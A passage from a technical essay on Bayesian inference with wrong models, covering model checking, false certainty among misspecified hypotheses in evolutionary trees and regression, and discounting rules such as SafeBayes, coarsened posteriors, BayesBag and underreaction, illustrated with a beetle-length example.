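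Box illustrates this with ten trials and a prior for the success rate that has a mean of 0.2 and counts as much as 20 earlier trials. Three successes give a total of 0.42, which is no cause for concern. Eight successes give 0.0013. The posterior mean is then 0.4, far from both the prior mean of 0.2 and the observed rate of 0.8, but the posterior looks as orderly as any other. If the agent is certain from the start that the rate is 0.2, its posterior never changes, and Box's check becomes the ordinary significance test of that rate.

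A vague prior makes some of these checks unavailable, because it implies no definite prediction for quantities such as the mean. A posterior predictive check avoids the difficulty by making its predictions after fitting. According to Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, Irwin Guttman introduced the idea in 1967 and Donald Rubin defined it formally in 1984. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that applied Bayesians need such calculations as well as Bayes' rule. The procedure has three steps, which the agent repeats many times:

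1. Draw parameter values from the posterior.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size as the real one, using those values.
3. Compute some feature of the simulated data, such as the largest value, and compare it with the same feature of the real data.

The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulations in which the feature is at least as extreme as in the real data. Gelman and colleagues prefer plots where possible. They modelled deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64, assuming that the death rate rises with age and rises faster at older ages. An overall measure of misfit gave a borderline p-value of 6.3 per cent. A plot of nine simulated data sets beside the real one showed that the misfit was mostly at the later ages.

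### Checking the Gaussian fit to the beetles

Suppose hypothesis A is true, so that the beetles come in two equally common varieties, and the agent measures 200 beetles. Its model is N(0, 5), the best Gaussian fit under both A and B. The table compares this model's predictions for four features of the sample with the values typical under A and B.

| Feature of 200 lengths | Prediction of N(0, 5), with standard error | Typical value under A | Typical value under B |
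|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 ± 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 5 ± 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kurtosis | 3 ± 0.35 | 1.72 (3.7 standard errors low) | 3.64 (1.8 high) |
| Share within 1 mm of the mean | 34.5% ± 3.4% | 15.7% (5.6 low) | 51.2% (5.0 high) |

Tests of the mean and variance pass because the agent chose the Gaussian to match them.

The model also passes Box's overall check. The probability density of a whole sample under N(0, 5) depends only on the sum of the squared data, so less probable data sets are those with a larger sum. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, show that when the agent is sure of the mean and variance, the check reduces to dividing this sum by the variance and comparing the ratio with a chi-squared distribution. For 200 beetles, the model predicts a ratio of about 200, and A also gives about 200. An agent that asks only how improbable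 its data are under a Gaussian is therefore testing the variance again.

The kurtosis test works because fewer than one sample in 9,000 from N(0, 5) would have a kurtosis as low as 1.72, while samples of 200 from A nearly always have a kurtosis within 0.2 of 1.72. The result doesn't depend on the agent's prior for the mean and variance. Kurtosis depends only on the standardised residuals (each observation's distance from the sample mean, divided by the sample standard deviation), and Bailey and Box point out that if the data are Gaussian, these residuals have the same joint distribution whatever the true mean and variance are.

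So a useful check must look at something that the family does not fit, but that alone isn't enough. If B were true, the kurtosis test would miss the misfit in more than half of samples of 200, although it would detect it in nearly all samples of 1,000. Counting the beetles near the mean reveals the Gaussian's misfit in samples of 200 under either hypothesis. No single feature is best for every kind of error, so an agent that doesn't know what is wrong with its model has to try several.

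The agent must also have kept the data. Bailey and Box take a textbook example by Morris DeGroot, with ten observations summarised by their mean and their sum of squared deviations. Both summaries agree well with the prior. But DeGroot gives nothing else, so Bailey and Box cannot test whether the observations are Gaussian. A Gaussian agent needs only these two numbers for updating, so it may well discard the rest, and then it can't discover that the lengths have two peaks.

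Rejecting N(0, 5) gives the agent no reason to prefer A to B, because it used that model for both. To choose between them, it has to work out what each claim implies for kurtosis, the feature the model failed to match. In samples of 200, A implies a kurtosis of 1.72 with a standard error of about 0.08, while B implies 3.64 with a standard error of about 0.33. An observed value of 1.72 is almost six standard errors too low for B. If the agent uses these predictions as new likelihoods, its odds move strongly toward A. If it can't derive the predictions, it needs to fit a flexible model to specimens of each kind.

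Both claims may also be wrong. If there is a single variety with lengths spread evenly over an interval, the kurtosis is 1.8, which is too close to 1.72 to tell apart reliably with a sample of 200 beetles. But with a variance of 5, 26 per cent of its lengths would fall within 1 millimetre of the mean, compared with 16 per cent under A.

### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check compares the data with a model the agent fitted to the same data. Critics object, with reason, that this uses the data twice and makes the model look better than it is. For example, if the agent fits a Gaussian with a flat prior on the mean, exactly half the simulated means exceed the observed one, whatever the data are, so a check of the mean can never fail.

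The loss of power can be large even for less obvious features. Gelman and colleagues consider a model with 200 parameters and 250 observations. In a classical test, the discrepancy between the data and the best fit is 80, against an expected value of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, which is strong evidence of misfit. Their posterior predictive version averages over the posterior, and the standard deviation rises to 30, so the same data look unremarkable. They reply that such a misfit may not harm the conclusions the agent wants to draw.

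In *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), Gelman answers the general objection by saying that a check with low power tests a feature of the data that the model fits almost automatically. On this view, the model correctly passes the check on the mean, since a Gaussian fitted to any data set reproduces its mean, but passing doesn't show whether the model fits the other features. The kurtosis check on A keeps its power because fitting a mean and a variance doesn't bring the model's kurtosis any closer to that of the data.

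Revising the model also carries a risk, because an agent that checks enough features will find something odd even when the model is correct. With twenty independent checks at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. If the agent then invents a hypothesis to explain the oddity and updates on the same data, it counts the pattern that suggested the hypothesis as evidence for it. Box knew that people can see some pattern in almost any data, and wanted significance tests to guard against this. He also thought of research as a series of experiments, with new data following each revision, and his rule of thumb was to spend no more than a quarter of the budget on the first experiment.

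The worry hardly applies to A and B, because each claim implied its data law before anyone measured a beetle. If the agent goes back to its original prior and recomputes its odds with those laws, it gets exactly the posterior it would have reached by using them from the start. The kurtosis check only prompted the correction. An agent that thought of two varieties only after seeing two peaks is in a weaker position and should test the idea on new beetles.

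### What a probability of 0.9 could mean

*New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018), by the philosopher Olav Vassend, argues that many scientists can't be using the probability of a hypothesis in the usual sense, as a degree of belief that the hypothesis is true. Meteorologists, for example, may model a storm's highest wind speed as a power of the amount by which its lowest pressure is below 1,010 millibars. They derive the formula from assumptions they know to be physically impossible, so they know that no choice of parameters is exactly right. The axioms of probability then require them to give every choice a probability of zero, but in practice they spread a total probability of one over the choices and update it.

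Some statisticians have proposed using odds instead of probabilities, arguing that models are neither true nor false. Vassend replies that odds of 5 to 1 between two such models are just as hard to interpret.

The puzzle does not arise in quite this form for A, because the claim "there are two equally common varieties" can be true, so a belief of 0.9 in it can have the usual meaning. Once the agent has run the kurtosis check, it knows that the Gaussian it attached to the claim is false. The proposed answers differ in whether they are about the claim or the Gaussian.

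#### Belief about which model is closest

In *Bayesian inference with misspecified models*, Walker (2013) defends applying Bayes' rule to a model that the agent knows is wrong. De Blasi explains in *Discussion on article “Bayesian inference with misspecified models” by Stephen G. Walker* that the prior then describes the agent's opinion about which parameter has the smallest KL divergence from the true data distribution. Theorems like Berk's support this reading because they show that the posterior concentrates at that parameter when it is unique.

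Vassend objects that the prior and the likelihood are then about different propositions. Take the agent that considers only the rates 0.5 and 0.8 for a coin. The rate 0.5 is closer to the true rate, in KL divergence, whenever the true rate is below about 0.66, so its being closer doesn't imply that the coin lands heads half the time. Someone who starts with a uniform prior over all rates and learns only that 0.5 is closer would assign heads a probability of about 0.33, but the agent updates with a likelihood of 0.5 for heads.

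Vassend keeps the idea of closeness but treats the probability as an attitude toward the model itself, and rewrites the axioms to match. The agent must choose a measure of closeness based on its goals. An engineer who fits a straight line to the storm data to design a strong building cares about the line's largest error. If wind speed is known to change slowly with pressure, the engineer should give steep lines little or no probability. Someone who cared only about the line's smallest error should favour steep lines, because they are more likely to cross the true curve somewhere. Vassend accepts that rational probabilities therefore depend partly on the agent's goals.

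Another philosopher, Jan Sprenger, reads the probability as how probable the hypothesis would be under the false supposition that one of the hypotheses on the list is true. Vassend argues that the two readings are equivalent, because any ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth gives a ranking of possible worlds by closeness to the actual one, and vice versa. In his reply, *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), Ilkka Niiniluoto accepts the basic idea but finds that the technical details need correction.

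It is harder to justify using Bayes' rule to update beliefs about closeness to the truth. Vassend concedes that the standard arguments for the rule depend on the standard meaning of probability. For example, the agent that considers only the rates 0.25 and 0.75 for a fair coin repeatedly becomes almost certain of one or the other, although both are equally close to the truth. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) notes that even when the rule finds the closest parameter, it remains unclear how, if at all, that parameter relates to the quantity an economist wanted to know.

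For A and B, this reading fails if it applies to the fitted models. Both are N(0, 5), so neither can be closer, and a belief of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other makes no sense. In *Bayesian Estimation of the Discrepancy with Misspecified Parametric Models*, De Blasi and Walker (2013) extend the approach by first finding the closest member of the family and then estimating how the data law differs from it. De Blasi describes this difference as a correction function, the true density divided by the fitted one. At the mean length it is 0.30 under A and 1.68 under B, so an agent that estimated it could tell them apart. The agent has to learn the Gaussian before the correction, because every Gaussian has some correction that reproduces the data law exactly, and fitting both together would not single out the closest Gaussian.

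#### Models as tools

Gelman and Shalizi would rather not give models probabilities of being true. They compare the Bayesian agent to an employee who is certain that one of the listed models is true, and the statistician to an employer who knows better and has to check the employee's work from outside. In their view, Bayes' rule shows what a set of assumptions implies given the data. The scientist then tests those implications and replaces the assumptions when the implications fail.

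Gelman and Shalizi's best evidence is a study of American voters by Gelman and others, who began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Plots of the data beside the fitted curves showed that it did not. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never computed the probability that any of their models was true. Gelman and Shalizi also note that physicists knew Newtonian mechanics had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it, which is hard to describe as a comparison of listed hypotheses.

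An agent that followed this advice would reject N(0, 5), see two peaks in a plot of the beetle data, and build a model that has them. But if it must decide now, perhaps whether to protect one habitat or two, it needs to know how probable A is compared with B, and it can't get that number from a series of rejected models. Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger model that contains both rivals as special cases. For the beetles, this could be a mixture in which the sizes of the varieties are free parameters. The agent would get a posterior for those sizes, and its decision would still depend on how probable it thinks each range of sizes is. Gelman and Shalizi do allow that posterior probabilities of models can help with prediction, as long as nobody takes them too seriously.

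#### Hypotheses as partial claims

The agent can also treat N(0, 5) as a claim about only the mean and variance. This claim is an incomplete model, equivalent to the set of all data distributions with mean 0 and variance 5. It is true under A, B and countless other hypotheses, so an agent can be 90 per cent sure of it in the ordinary sense of probability.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, show that an agent can update beliefs about a quantity such as a mean or median without modelling the whole data distribution. The agent instead uses a loss function that measures how badly a candidate value fits each observation. For a median, the natural loss is the distance between the candidate and the observation. The usual Bayesian update is the special case where this loss is the log loss of a full model.

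However, partial claims predict little. Under N(0, 5), about 7 per cent of lengths are more than 4 millimetres from the mean. From the mean and variance alone, Chebyshev's inequality implies only that the share is at most 31 per cent. The true share is 2 per cent under A and 12.5 per cent under B, so the Gaussian figure is wrong in both cases, though the bound holds. For the share of lengths within 1 millimetre of the mean, the partial claim allows anything from zero to almost 100 per cent. A partial claim also can't serve as a likelihood in Bayes' rule, because it doesn't give the data a single probability.

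A forecaster can also learn from such partial claims through betting. Each claim is assigned a trader who bets against any forecast that conflicts with it. If the claim is true, the trader makes money on average, so forecasts that no trader can exploit forever must come to agree with the claim. Under some technical conditions, one forecaster can satisfy every true claim on a countable list this way, even if no claim on the list describes the data completely.

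On this reading, the Gaussian agent has good evidence for a mean of 0 and a variance of 5, but its belief of 0.9 in A has not changed from its prior. To tell A from B, it first has to think of a partial claim on which they disagree, such as "fewer than a third of the lengths are within 1 millimetre of the mean", which is true under A and false under B. It can then settle that claim by counting a few dozen beetles.

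## From 2007: false certainty among wrong hypotheses, and rules that discount evidence

An agent may learn that its model is wrong but have no better one, and still have to choose among its hypotheses. If it keeps using Bayes' rule, it can become certain of a hypothesis that fits no better than its rivals, or even of one that fits worse. In 2007 Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved that an agent can go on believing bad models forever, even when its list contains a better one. Other researchers then found false certainty in evolutionary biology, economics and neuroscience, and statisticians proposed rules that give evidence less weight than Bayes' rule does.

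### Evolutionary trees with a probability of one

Biologists use DNA sequences to infer the tree that shows how species split from their common ancestors. Many apply Bayes' rule, with each possible tree as a hypothesis. Yang and Zhu (2018) recount in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that the first such calculation covered five species of apes and gave one tree a posterior of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the DNA. Posteriors of 100 per cent have since become so common that biologists usually print only the lower ones. Some of this certainty must be false, because the same data can make conflicting trees nearly certain under different models of how DNA changes.

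To explain this, Yang and Zhu worked out what happens in large samples when two hypotheses fit the data equally well. The answer depends on whether their best fits are the same distribution:

- If the two hypotheses have identical models, the posterior stays at a fixed value such as one half. They call this behaviour good.
- If the models differ but their best fits coincide, the posterior varies from one data set to the next, however large the data sets are. This is the bad behaviour.
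- If the best fits differ and are equally wrong, the posterior is close to 1 in half of all data sets and close to 0 in the other half. This is the ugly behaviour.

As an example of the bad case, suppose a balance has no bias and the agent asks whether it reads too low or too high. Both hypotheses allow biases arbitrarily close to zero, so their best fits coincide. If the agent knows the variance of the measurement errors, its posterior for "too low" is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and it is more than 95 per cent sure of one answer or the other in 10 per cent of data sets. If it believes the variance is a ninth of its true value, that share rises to 58 per cent.

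The ugly case involves a fair coin and two models with heads rates of 0.4 and 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior is still between 1 and 99 per cent in 27 per cent of runs. After a million tosses, this is true of fewer than 1 per cent. If the lower rate is 0.42 instead of 0.4, that model is slightly closer to the truth, and the posterior eventually concentrates on it. Yet after 1,000 tosses the agent is more than 99 per cent sure of 0.6 in 14.8 per cent of runs. Such errors occur in over 1 per cent of runs at sample sizes from 36 to 11,611 tosses. They arise only when the true rate lies between those of the two models. With rates of 0.40 and 0.42, both below the truth, the posterior settles on the closer model without this problem.

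Evolutionary trees behave like the coin. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species with no inner branch in their tree, so that the data favour none of the three possible ways of pairing the species. Some sites changed faster than others, but the model used in the analysis gave all sites the same rate. Under this wrong model, each of the three trees fits best with a short inner branch, though the true tree has none, and the three best-fitting distributions differ. One tree or another received more than 99 per cent of the belief in 8 per cent of the data sets with the shortest sequences and in 97 per cent of those with the longest.

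In a second simulation, one of the three trees was true, with a very short inner branch, and the analysis again ignored the varying rates. A wrong tree received a posterior probability above 99 per cent in 3.8 per cent of data sets with 1,000 sites and in 16.6 per cent of those with 10,000. With enough data, the true tree's posterior probability must approach 100 per cent, but over this range more data made false certainty more common.

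Biologists had another explanation for the extreme posteriors, which was that neighbouring sites may not change independently, so the usual analysis may overstate the amount of evidence. That should affect genes more than the DNA between them, but Yang and Zhu point out that the DNA between genes gives the more extreme posteriors. One could also blame the user for leaving the true model off the list. Yang and Zhu grant that this position is legitimate, but three decades of work on models of DNA change have not produced a true one.

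### An economy and a brain

The trees in these simulations were artificial. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the same instability in two published analyses. They randomly sampled the original data with replacement to create new data sets, and recomputed the posterior for each. Statisticians call each resampled data set a bootstrap replicate, and use the spread across replicates to estimate how much a result would vary if someone collected the data again.

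The first analysis compared nine versions of a model of the economy by Smets and Wouters, from which most central banks' models of this type descend. One version had a posterior probability of 0.99. In about 35 per cent of 1,000 replicates, some version had a posterior above 0.99, but five different versions did so across the replicates. Smets and Wouters also seem to have distrusted the 0.99 figure, since they kept using their basic version, whose posterior was 0.01.

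The second analysis used brain scans of 25 people listening to speech to infer which of three brain regions receives the sound first. The posterior probability for one region was 1.00. Across 10,000 resampled replicates, most of the decisive results favoured the same region, but a noticeable share favoured another just as decisively, and few results were indecisive. The resampling shows that a posterior of 1.00 greatly overstated how well data from 25 people could settle the question, though it can't show that the published answer is wrong.

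To find out where the instability comes from, Oelrich and colleagues calculated the variance of the log odds between two linear regression models that assume the same, known noise variance:

variance of log odds = r × d² + ½ r² × k

Here r is the true noise variance divided by the assumed one, and k is roughly the number of parameters that the models do not share. The term d² is the squared distance between the two models' best predictions, summed over the observations and measured in units of the assumed variance. Suppose r is 1 and the predictions differ by half a standard deviation of the noise at each of 400 observations, so that d² is 100. With five unshared parameters, the variance is 102.5 and the log odds have a standard deviation of about 10. A chance shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by more than 20,000.

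The formula does not include how badly either model fits. But two very wrong models can differ more from each other, and a model that underestimates the noise raises r. The formula also gives a reason against the common practice of choosing a few very different models to represent the range of possibilities, because this makes d² large.

### Belief that moves to worse and larger models

In these cases the agent was too sure of one of several comparable models. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a worse failure in an ordinary regression, where belief shifted from a good model to bad ones and at first shifted further as more data came in.

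Their agent predicts a number y by comparing models that use no inputs, the first input, the first two, and so on, up to 50. Each model assumes Gaussian noise with constant variance. The true y is a tenth of the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise whose variance is not constant. Each observation is equally likely to be a noisy point, with noise variance 1/20, or an easy point, where y and all the inputs are exactly zero. The KL projection has four inputs, the true coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two kinds of point. It is wrong only about the noise, and the prior gives it reasonable weight.

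Over 30 runs, the agent came to believe in models with far more than four inputs. These models predicted y poorly, and the agent greatly overestimated their accuracy. It recovered only at large sample sizes, and needed even more data when Grünwald and van Ommen offered it 100 inputs instead of 50. When they made the noise even, the same agent performed excellently with either number of inputs. In a version with polynomials, the true curve was a flat line, but after 100 observations, about half of them easy points, the agent's average curve had visible wiggles. AIC and several forms of cross-validation, which tests each model on data held back from fitting, also had severe problems when the noise was uneven.

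The easy points lie exactly on the true curve, so they ought to help. They do harm because they make a mixture of bad models predict better than the best single one. Suppose, as a simplified case, that the agent spreads its belief over many complicated curves, all of which pass through zero at the easy points and assume a noise variance of 1/80. At the noisy points, the curves scatter around the truth with a variance of 3/80. The mixture's variance is then 1/80 at the easy points and 1/80 + 3/80 = 1/20 at the noisy ones, where it matches the data law. No single model can do this, because each has only one noise variance. Compared with the best single model, the average gains in log-likelihood are

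| | One of the curves | The mixture of curves |
|---|---|---|
| At an easy point | +0.35 nats | +0.35 nats |
| At a noisy point | −2.15 nats | +0.15 nats |
| Average over both | −0.90 nats | +0.25 nats |

Bayes' rule rewards the mixture. The likelihood it gives to a group of models, such as all those with 50 inputs, is a product of the group's successive predictions, and each prediction is a mixture weighted by current belief:

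ln P(data | group) = ln P(x₁ | group) + ln P(x₂ | x₁, group) + ln P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, group) + …

A group can therefore win even if every member predicts badly. In the real experiments, the curves had also bent toward the same noisy observations, so their errors did not cancel and their average also predicted y poorly.

Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, a term from data compression, where a shorter code corresponds to a higher likelihood. If the agent's prior and models were right, the probability that the mixture beats a model drawn from the prior by at least K nats would be at most e^(−K). In one run the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best model after about 90 observations, which would have had a probability below one in ten trillion. The experimenters could see this because they knew which model was best, which the agent did not know.

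### Why the concentration theorems still hold

These experiments do not contradict Berk's theorem. With at most 50 inputs, enough data will fix every coefficient. The curves then stop scattering, the mixture shrinks to a single model and its advantage disappears. The theorem does not specify how much data this takes, and the amount grows with each added input. With infinitely many inputs, some coefficients would always remain unfixed, and Grünwald and van Ommen expect that belief would never recover. They did not prove this for regression. Grünwald and Langford's proof is for a more artificial classification problem that also contains easy points.

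The theorems for wrong models with infinitely many parameters do not answer the question, because De Blasi and Walker's conditions, which are among the weakest known, do not hold in this regression.

A result that goes back to Andrew Barron, which holds under almost no conditions, shows how both outcomes are possible. Averaged over time, the KL divergence of the agent's predictions from the data law exceeds that of the best single model by at most a small amount, here of the order of (ln n)/n. The agent can meet this bound by concentrating on the best model, or by mixing bad models whose combined prediction is better than the best model's. The second is impossible if the agent's set of models is convex, because every mixture of its models is then also in the set and can't predict better than the best one. Gaussians with constant noise variance do not form a convex set, since a mixture of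 two of them can have two peaks.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

A simple way to discount evidence is to raise the likelihood to a power η between zero and one before applying Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Statisticians call the result a generalised, fractional or alpha-posterior. At η = 1 it is the usual posterior, and at η = 0 the agent never learns. In between, each observation adds η times its usual amount to the log odds.

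A small enough power η removes the mixture's advantage, much as it controlled the likelihood ratios in Kleijn and van der Vaart's proof. Here q* is the best model, q is a rival and p is the true distribution of the data. For the coin with a heads rate of 0.6 and models of 0.5 and 0.8, the average of (q(x)/q*(x))^η is below one when η is below about 0.38. If this average is at most one for every model on the list, then p(x) × (q(x)/q*(x))^η behaves like a probability distribution, and it equals p when q = q*. Updating with the power is then the same as ordinary updating in a correct model, so the usual consistency theorems apply. Learning slows by a factor of about 1/η.

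The right power depends on the unknown data law, so the agent has to estimate it. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm does this in three steps:

1. List some candidate powers. The experiments used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), which makes 25.
2. For each power, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the posterior from the earlier ones. Then record the log loss that a model drawn from this posterior would suffer on the new observation, averaged over the draw.
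3. Add up the losses and choose the power with the smallest total.

The second step scores each model separately and then averages the scores, whereas Bayes' rule averages the predictions first and scores the mixture. In the simplified case in the table, the mixture beats the best model by 0.25 nats per observation, but the models in the mixture do worse than the best model by 0.90 on average, so SafeBayes would disfavor them. Choosing η by its likelihood, or putting a prior on it, would favor the mixture again, and this approach failed badly in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments with one large regression model.

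SafeBayes did well where Bayes' rule had failed. With uneven noise it needed about twice as many observations as with even noise, as one would expect when half the points carry little information. With even noise it was slightly worse than Bayes' rule at choosing among models. In a follow-up, Rianne de Heide found similar gains on data about temperatures at Seattle's airport and air pollution in London. The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 25 powers and 1,000 observations, the agent has to compute 25,000 posteriors.

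Raising the likelihood to a power η helps less when two hypotheses fit the data equally well on average. Suppose the models are N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) and the data come from N(0, 1). After 100 observations, the agent is more than 95 per cent sure of one model in 88 per cent of runs, and setting η = ½ lowers that share only to 77 per cent. The share still tends to 100 per cent as data accumulate, because the power shortens the steps of the random walk in the log odds without stopping it. SafeBayes cannot find a better power here because the two models have the same average loss, so every power has the same expected score.

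A single power η also cannot correct the width of every belief. When a Gaussian agent estimates the mean and variance of beetle lengths, its usual belief about the mean already has the right width. Its usual belief about the variance is too wide under hypothesis A, where correcting it would take η ≈ 2.8, and too narrow under B, where it would take η ≈ 0.76.

### Treating the data as approximately right

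SafeBayes has to discover how much to discount. If the agent has some idea of how wrong its model is, it can use that instead. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, suppose that ideal data X would follow the model exactly, while the observed data x are a slightly corrupted version. Conditioning on X being equal to x is then a mistake. The agent should condition only on the two being close:

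coarsened posterior = P( hypothesis | D(x‖X) < R )

where D(x‖X) is the KL divergence between the two sets of observed frequencies. The tolerance R is itself uncertain, with an exponential distribution whose mean is 1/α. The agent sets α by deciding how much corruption it expects. For large samples the result is close to an ordinary posterior with

η = α / (α + n)

so n observations count as nα/(α + n), which never exceeds α.

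In the main illustration, a laboratory tests whether a success rate is exactly one half, against an alternative with a uniform prior over all rates. It expects procedural errors to shift the observed rate by about 0.02, which leads to α = 1,250. Suppose the true rate is one half but the errors shift the data to 0.51. At typical frequencies, the odds under Bayes' rule favour the alternative after about 24,000 trials, and reach about two million to one after 100,000. The coarsened posterior for one half stays near 96 per cent however many trials follow. If the data come in at 0.56, well beyond the tolerance, that posterior falls to about 0.3 per cent, so the laboratory can still reject the hypothesis.

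Miller and Dunson also fitted mixtures of Gaussians to data from two skewed components. The usual posterior kept adding components, while the coarsened one concentrated on two. The coarsened posterior is therefore more useful to a biologist who wants to count beetle varieties.

The computation costs no more than Bayes' rule, because the agent only changes one exponent. What it gives up is certainty. As n grows, the log odds between two fixed hypotheses approach

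log odds before + α × ( D(p‖b) − D(p‖a) )

and then stop. Equally wrong hypotheses therefore return to their prior odds in the end. This can take a long time. For the fair coin with models of 0.25 and 0.75 and α = 1,250, the log odds still have a standard deviation of about 19 after 1,250 tosses, and it falls to 1.4 only after a million.

Tolerating a large misfit means discounting most of the evidence. Under hypothesis A, the Gaussian N(0, 5) lies 0.172 nats from the data distribution. If the agent sets its average tolerance to that figure, α is 5.8, and a million beetles count as fewer than six. Its odds for A over D, whose mean length is one millimetre greater, can then never grow by more than a factor of 1.8, even though the Gaussian model gets the mean exactly right. Because one tolerance covers the whole distribution, allowing for an error in the shape also discounts the evidence about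 the mean.

### Averaging over resampled data

Oelrich and colleagues used resampling to expose unstable posteriors. The agent can also use it as a repair, by averaging the posteriors from all the resampled data sets. Biologists tried this on evolutionary trees in 2002 and 2003, and Peter Bühlmann later named it BayesBag. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, supplied the theory for choosing among models. The agent starts with N observations and proceeds as follows:

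1. Draw M observations at random from the N, with replacement.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to the resampled data as if they were the real data.
3. Repeat this B times and average:

bagged posterior of A = (1/B) × ( P(A | sample 1) + … + P(A | sample B) )

When two wrong models fit equally well and M = N, the bagged posterior of either model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent is therefore more than 95 per cent sure of one of the models in only a tenth of data sets. If M grows more slowly than N but faster than the square root of N, the bagged posterior tends to one half for any positive prior.

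For near ties, Huggins and Miller summarize the evidence with e, the mean of the log odds divided by their standard deviation. In large samples, the better model's ordinary posterior probability is close to 1 with probability Φ(e) and close to 0 otherwise, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Its bagged posterior probability with M = N behaves like Φ(W), where W is Gaussian with mean e and variance 1.

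For the models N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) with data from N(0.05, 1), e is 0.5 after 100 observations. By the limiting formula, the agent is then more than 95 per cent sure of the worse model in 26 per cent of runs and of the better model in 64 per cent. Bagging cuts these shares to under 2 per cent and about 13 per cent respectively.

Huggins and Miller recommend M = N^0.95 by default, or N^0.75 if the models are probably very wrong and data are plentiful. With N = 10,000 observations, these are about 6,300 and 1,000. They tested the method on choosing inputs for regressions and on evolutionary trees. It gave more stable answers than Bayes' rule when all the models were wrong, and slightly less confident ones when one of them was right. It requires about 100 posteriors instead of one, though a computer can calculate them in parallel. Smaller samples need more repetitions to cover the data. With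 N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, their bound shows that 139 repetitions are enough to be 99 per cent sure of using every observation.

### Reacting less and less

The repairs so far aim to bring belief to the nearest single model, or to hold it back when there is no clear winner. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that an agent can do better at prediction by going somewhere else. Their agent moves only part of the way from its current belief to the one Bayes' rule recommends:

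new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

Psychologists proposed this rule in the 1960s to describe people who underreact to evidence. Suppose the agent has finitely many hypotheses and there are finitely many outcomes, each possible under every hypothesis. Its predictions then converge to the mixture of its models closest to the data law, provided the fraction γ shrinks at the right rate as observations accumulate. Its sum over time must be infinite and the sum of its squares finite, as with γ = 1/n. If one of the models is true, the predictions converge to the truth, as they would under Bayes' rule.

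The fair coin with models of 0.25 and 0.75 shows why. Suppose the agent's belief in 0.75 is 0.8. Bayes' rule would raise it to 0.923 after heads and lower it to 0.571 after tails. These average 0.747, so updating moves the belief back toward one half on average. An agent that takes the full Bayesian step after each toss never settles, because the random variation from single tosses is too large relative to this average movement. If the agent takes only a small part of each step, the variation averages out and its belief settles at one half, where it predicts the correct rate of heads.

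If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the models are 0.5 and 0.8, the underreacting agent's belief settles at two thirds on 0.5 and one third on 0.8, so it again predicts 60 per cent. A Bayesian would become certain of 0.5 and forever lose an average of 0.020 nats per toss compared with predicting 60 per cent. In another example, every model the agent considers wrongly treats diet and sleep as independent causes of health. A mixture of such models can still make them correlated, so the underreacting agent eventually predicts the correlation correctly.

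Underreaction alone is not the cause. Bervoets and colleagues note that, with a fixed list of hypotheses, an agent that raises its likelihoods to a constant power between 0 and 1 also underreacts, yet behaves like a Bayesian in the long run. Each observation changes its beliefs less, but the evidence still accumulates without limit. Raising the likelihood to a power helps in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression for a different reason, which is that the number of parameters is large relative to the sample.

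The two approaches even treat mixtures in opposite ways. SafeBayes is designed to keep belief away from mixtures that predict better than the best single model, while the underreacting agent moves toward the best mixture it can find. Either can be right, depending on the purpose. A forecaster who needs only the probability of the next observation should want the mixture, but a scientist who wants the regression curve, or the hypothesis nearest the truth, should not. When the underreacting agent's belief settles at two thirds and one third, those numbers are weights for combining the models, not the probabilities that the models are true.

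### Discounted evidence in a network

Groups can discount evidence unintentionally. In a common scheme, each member of a network updates on its own observation by Bayes' rule and then averages its log odds with those of its neighbours. If K members give each other equal weight, the averaging divides every log-likelihood ratio by K but leaves a shared prior unchanged.

Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning*, calculated how much accuracy this loses when the agents' models are correct and the data are Gaussian. If ten agents all know that two hypotheses have true prior probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, the paper's formula implies that in the long run each agent picks the wrong hypothesis about eight times as often as a single agent with all the data would. This is true even if the network itself loses no information. Both error rates shrink toward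 zero, but their ratio stays at about eight. The agents can remove this loss by also raising the prior to the power 1/K, or by raising each likelihood to the power K.

An agent that discounts only its likelihoods therefore gives its prior more influence. If it instead raises its whole belief, including the prior, to a power, its confidence changes but its most probable hypothesis stays the same. Scala and colleagues use this to criticise earlier work that ranked learning rules by how fast belief in false hypotheses vanishes. Raising the beliefs under any rule to a higher power can produce any speed without increasing the number of correct decisions.

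### The beetle hypotheses under each rule

Hypotheses A and B, with two and three varieties of beetle, share the fitted model N(0, 5), so their likelihood ratio is 1 for any data. Let the agent start with a belief of 0.9 in B and 0.1 in A. Then

- with a power, the likelihood ratio is 1^η = 1, and the belief in B stays at 0.9
- with resampling, every posterior for B is 0.9, and so is their average
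- with underreaction, the new belief is (1 − γ) × 0.9 + γ × 0.9 = 0.9

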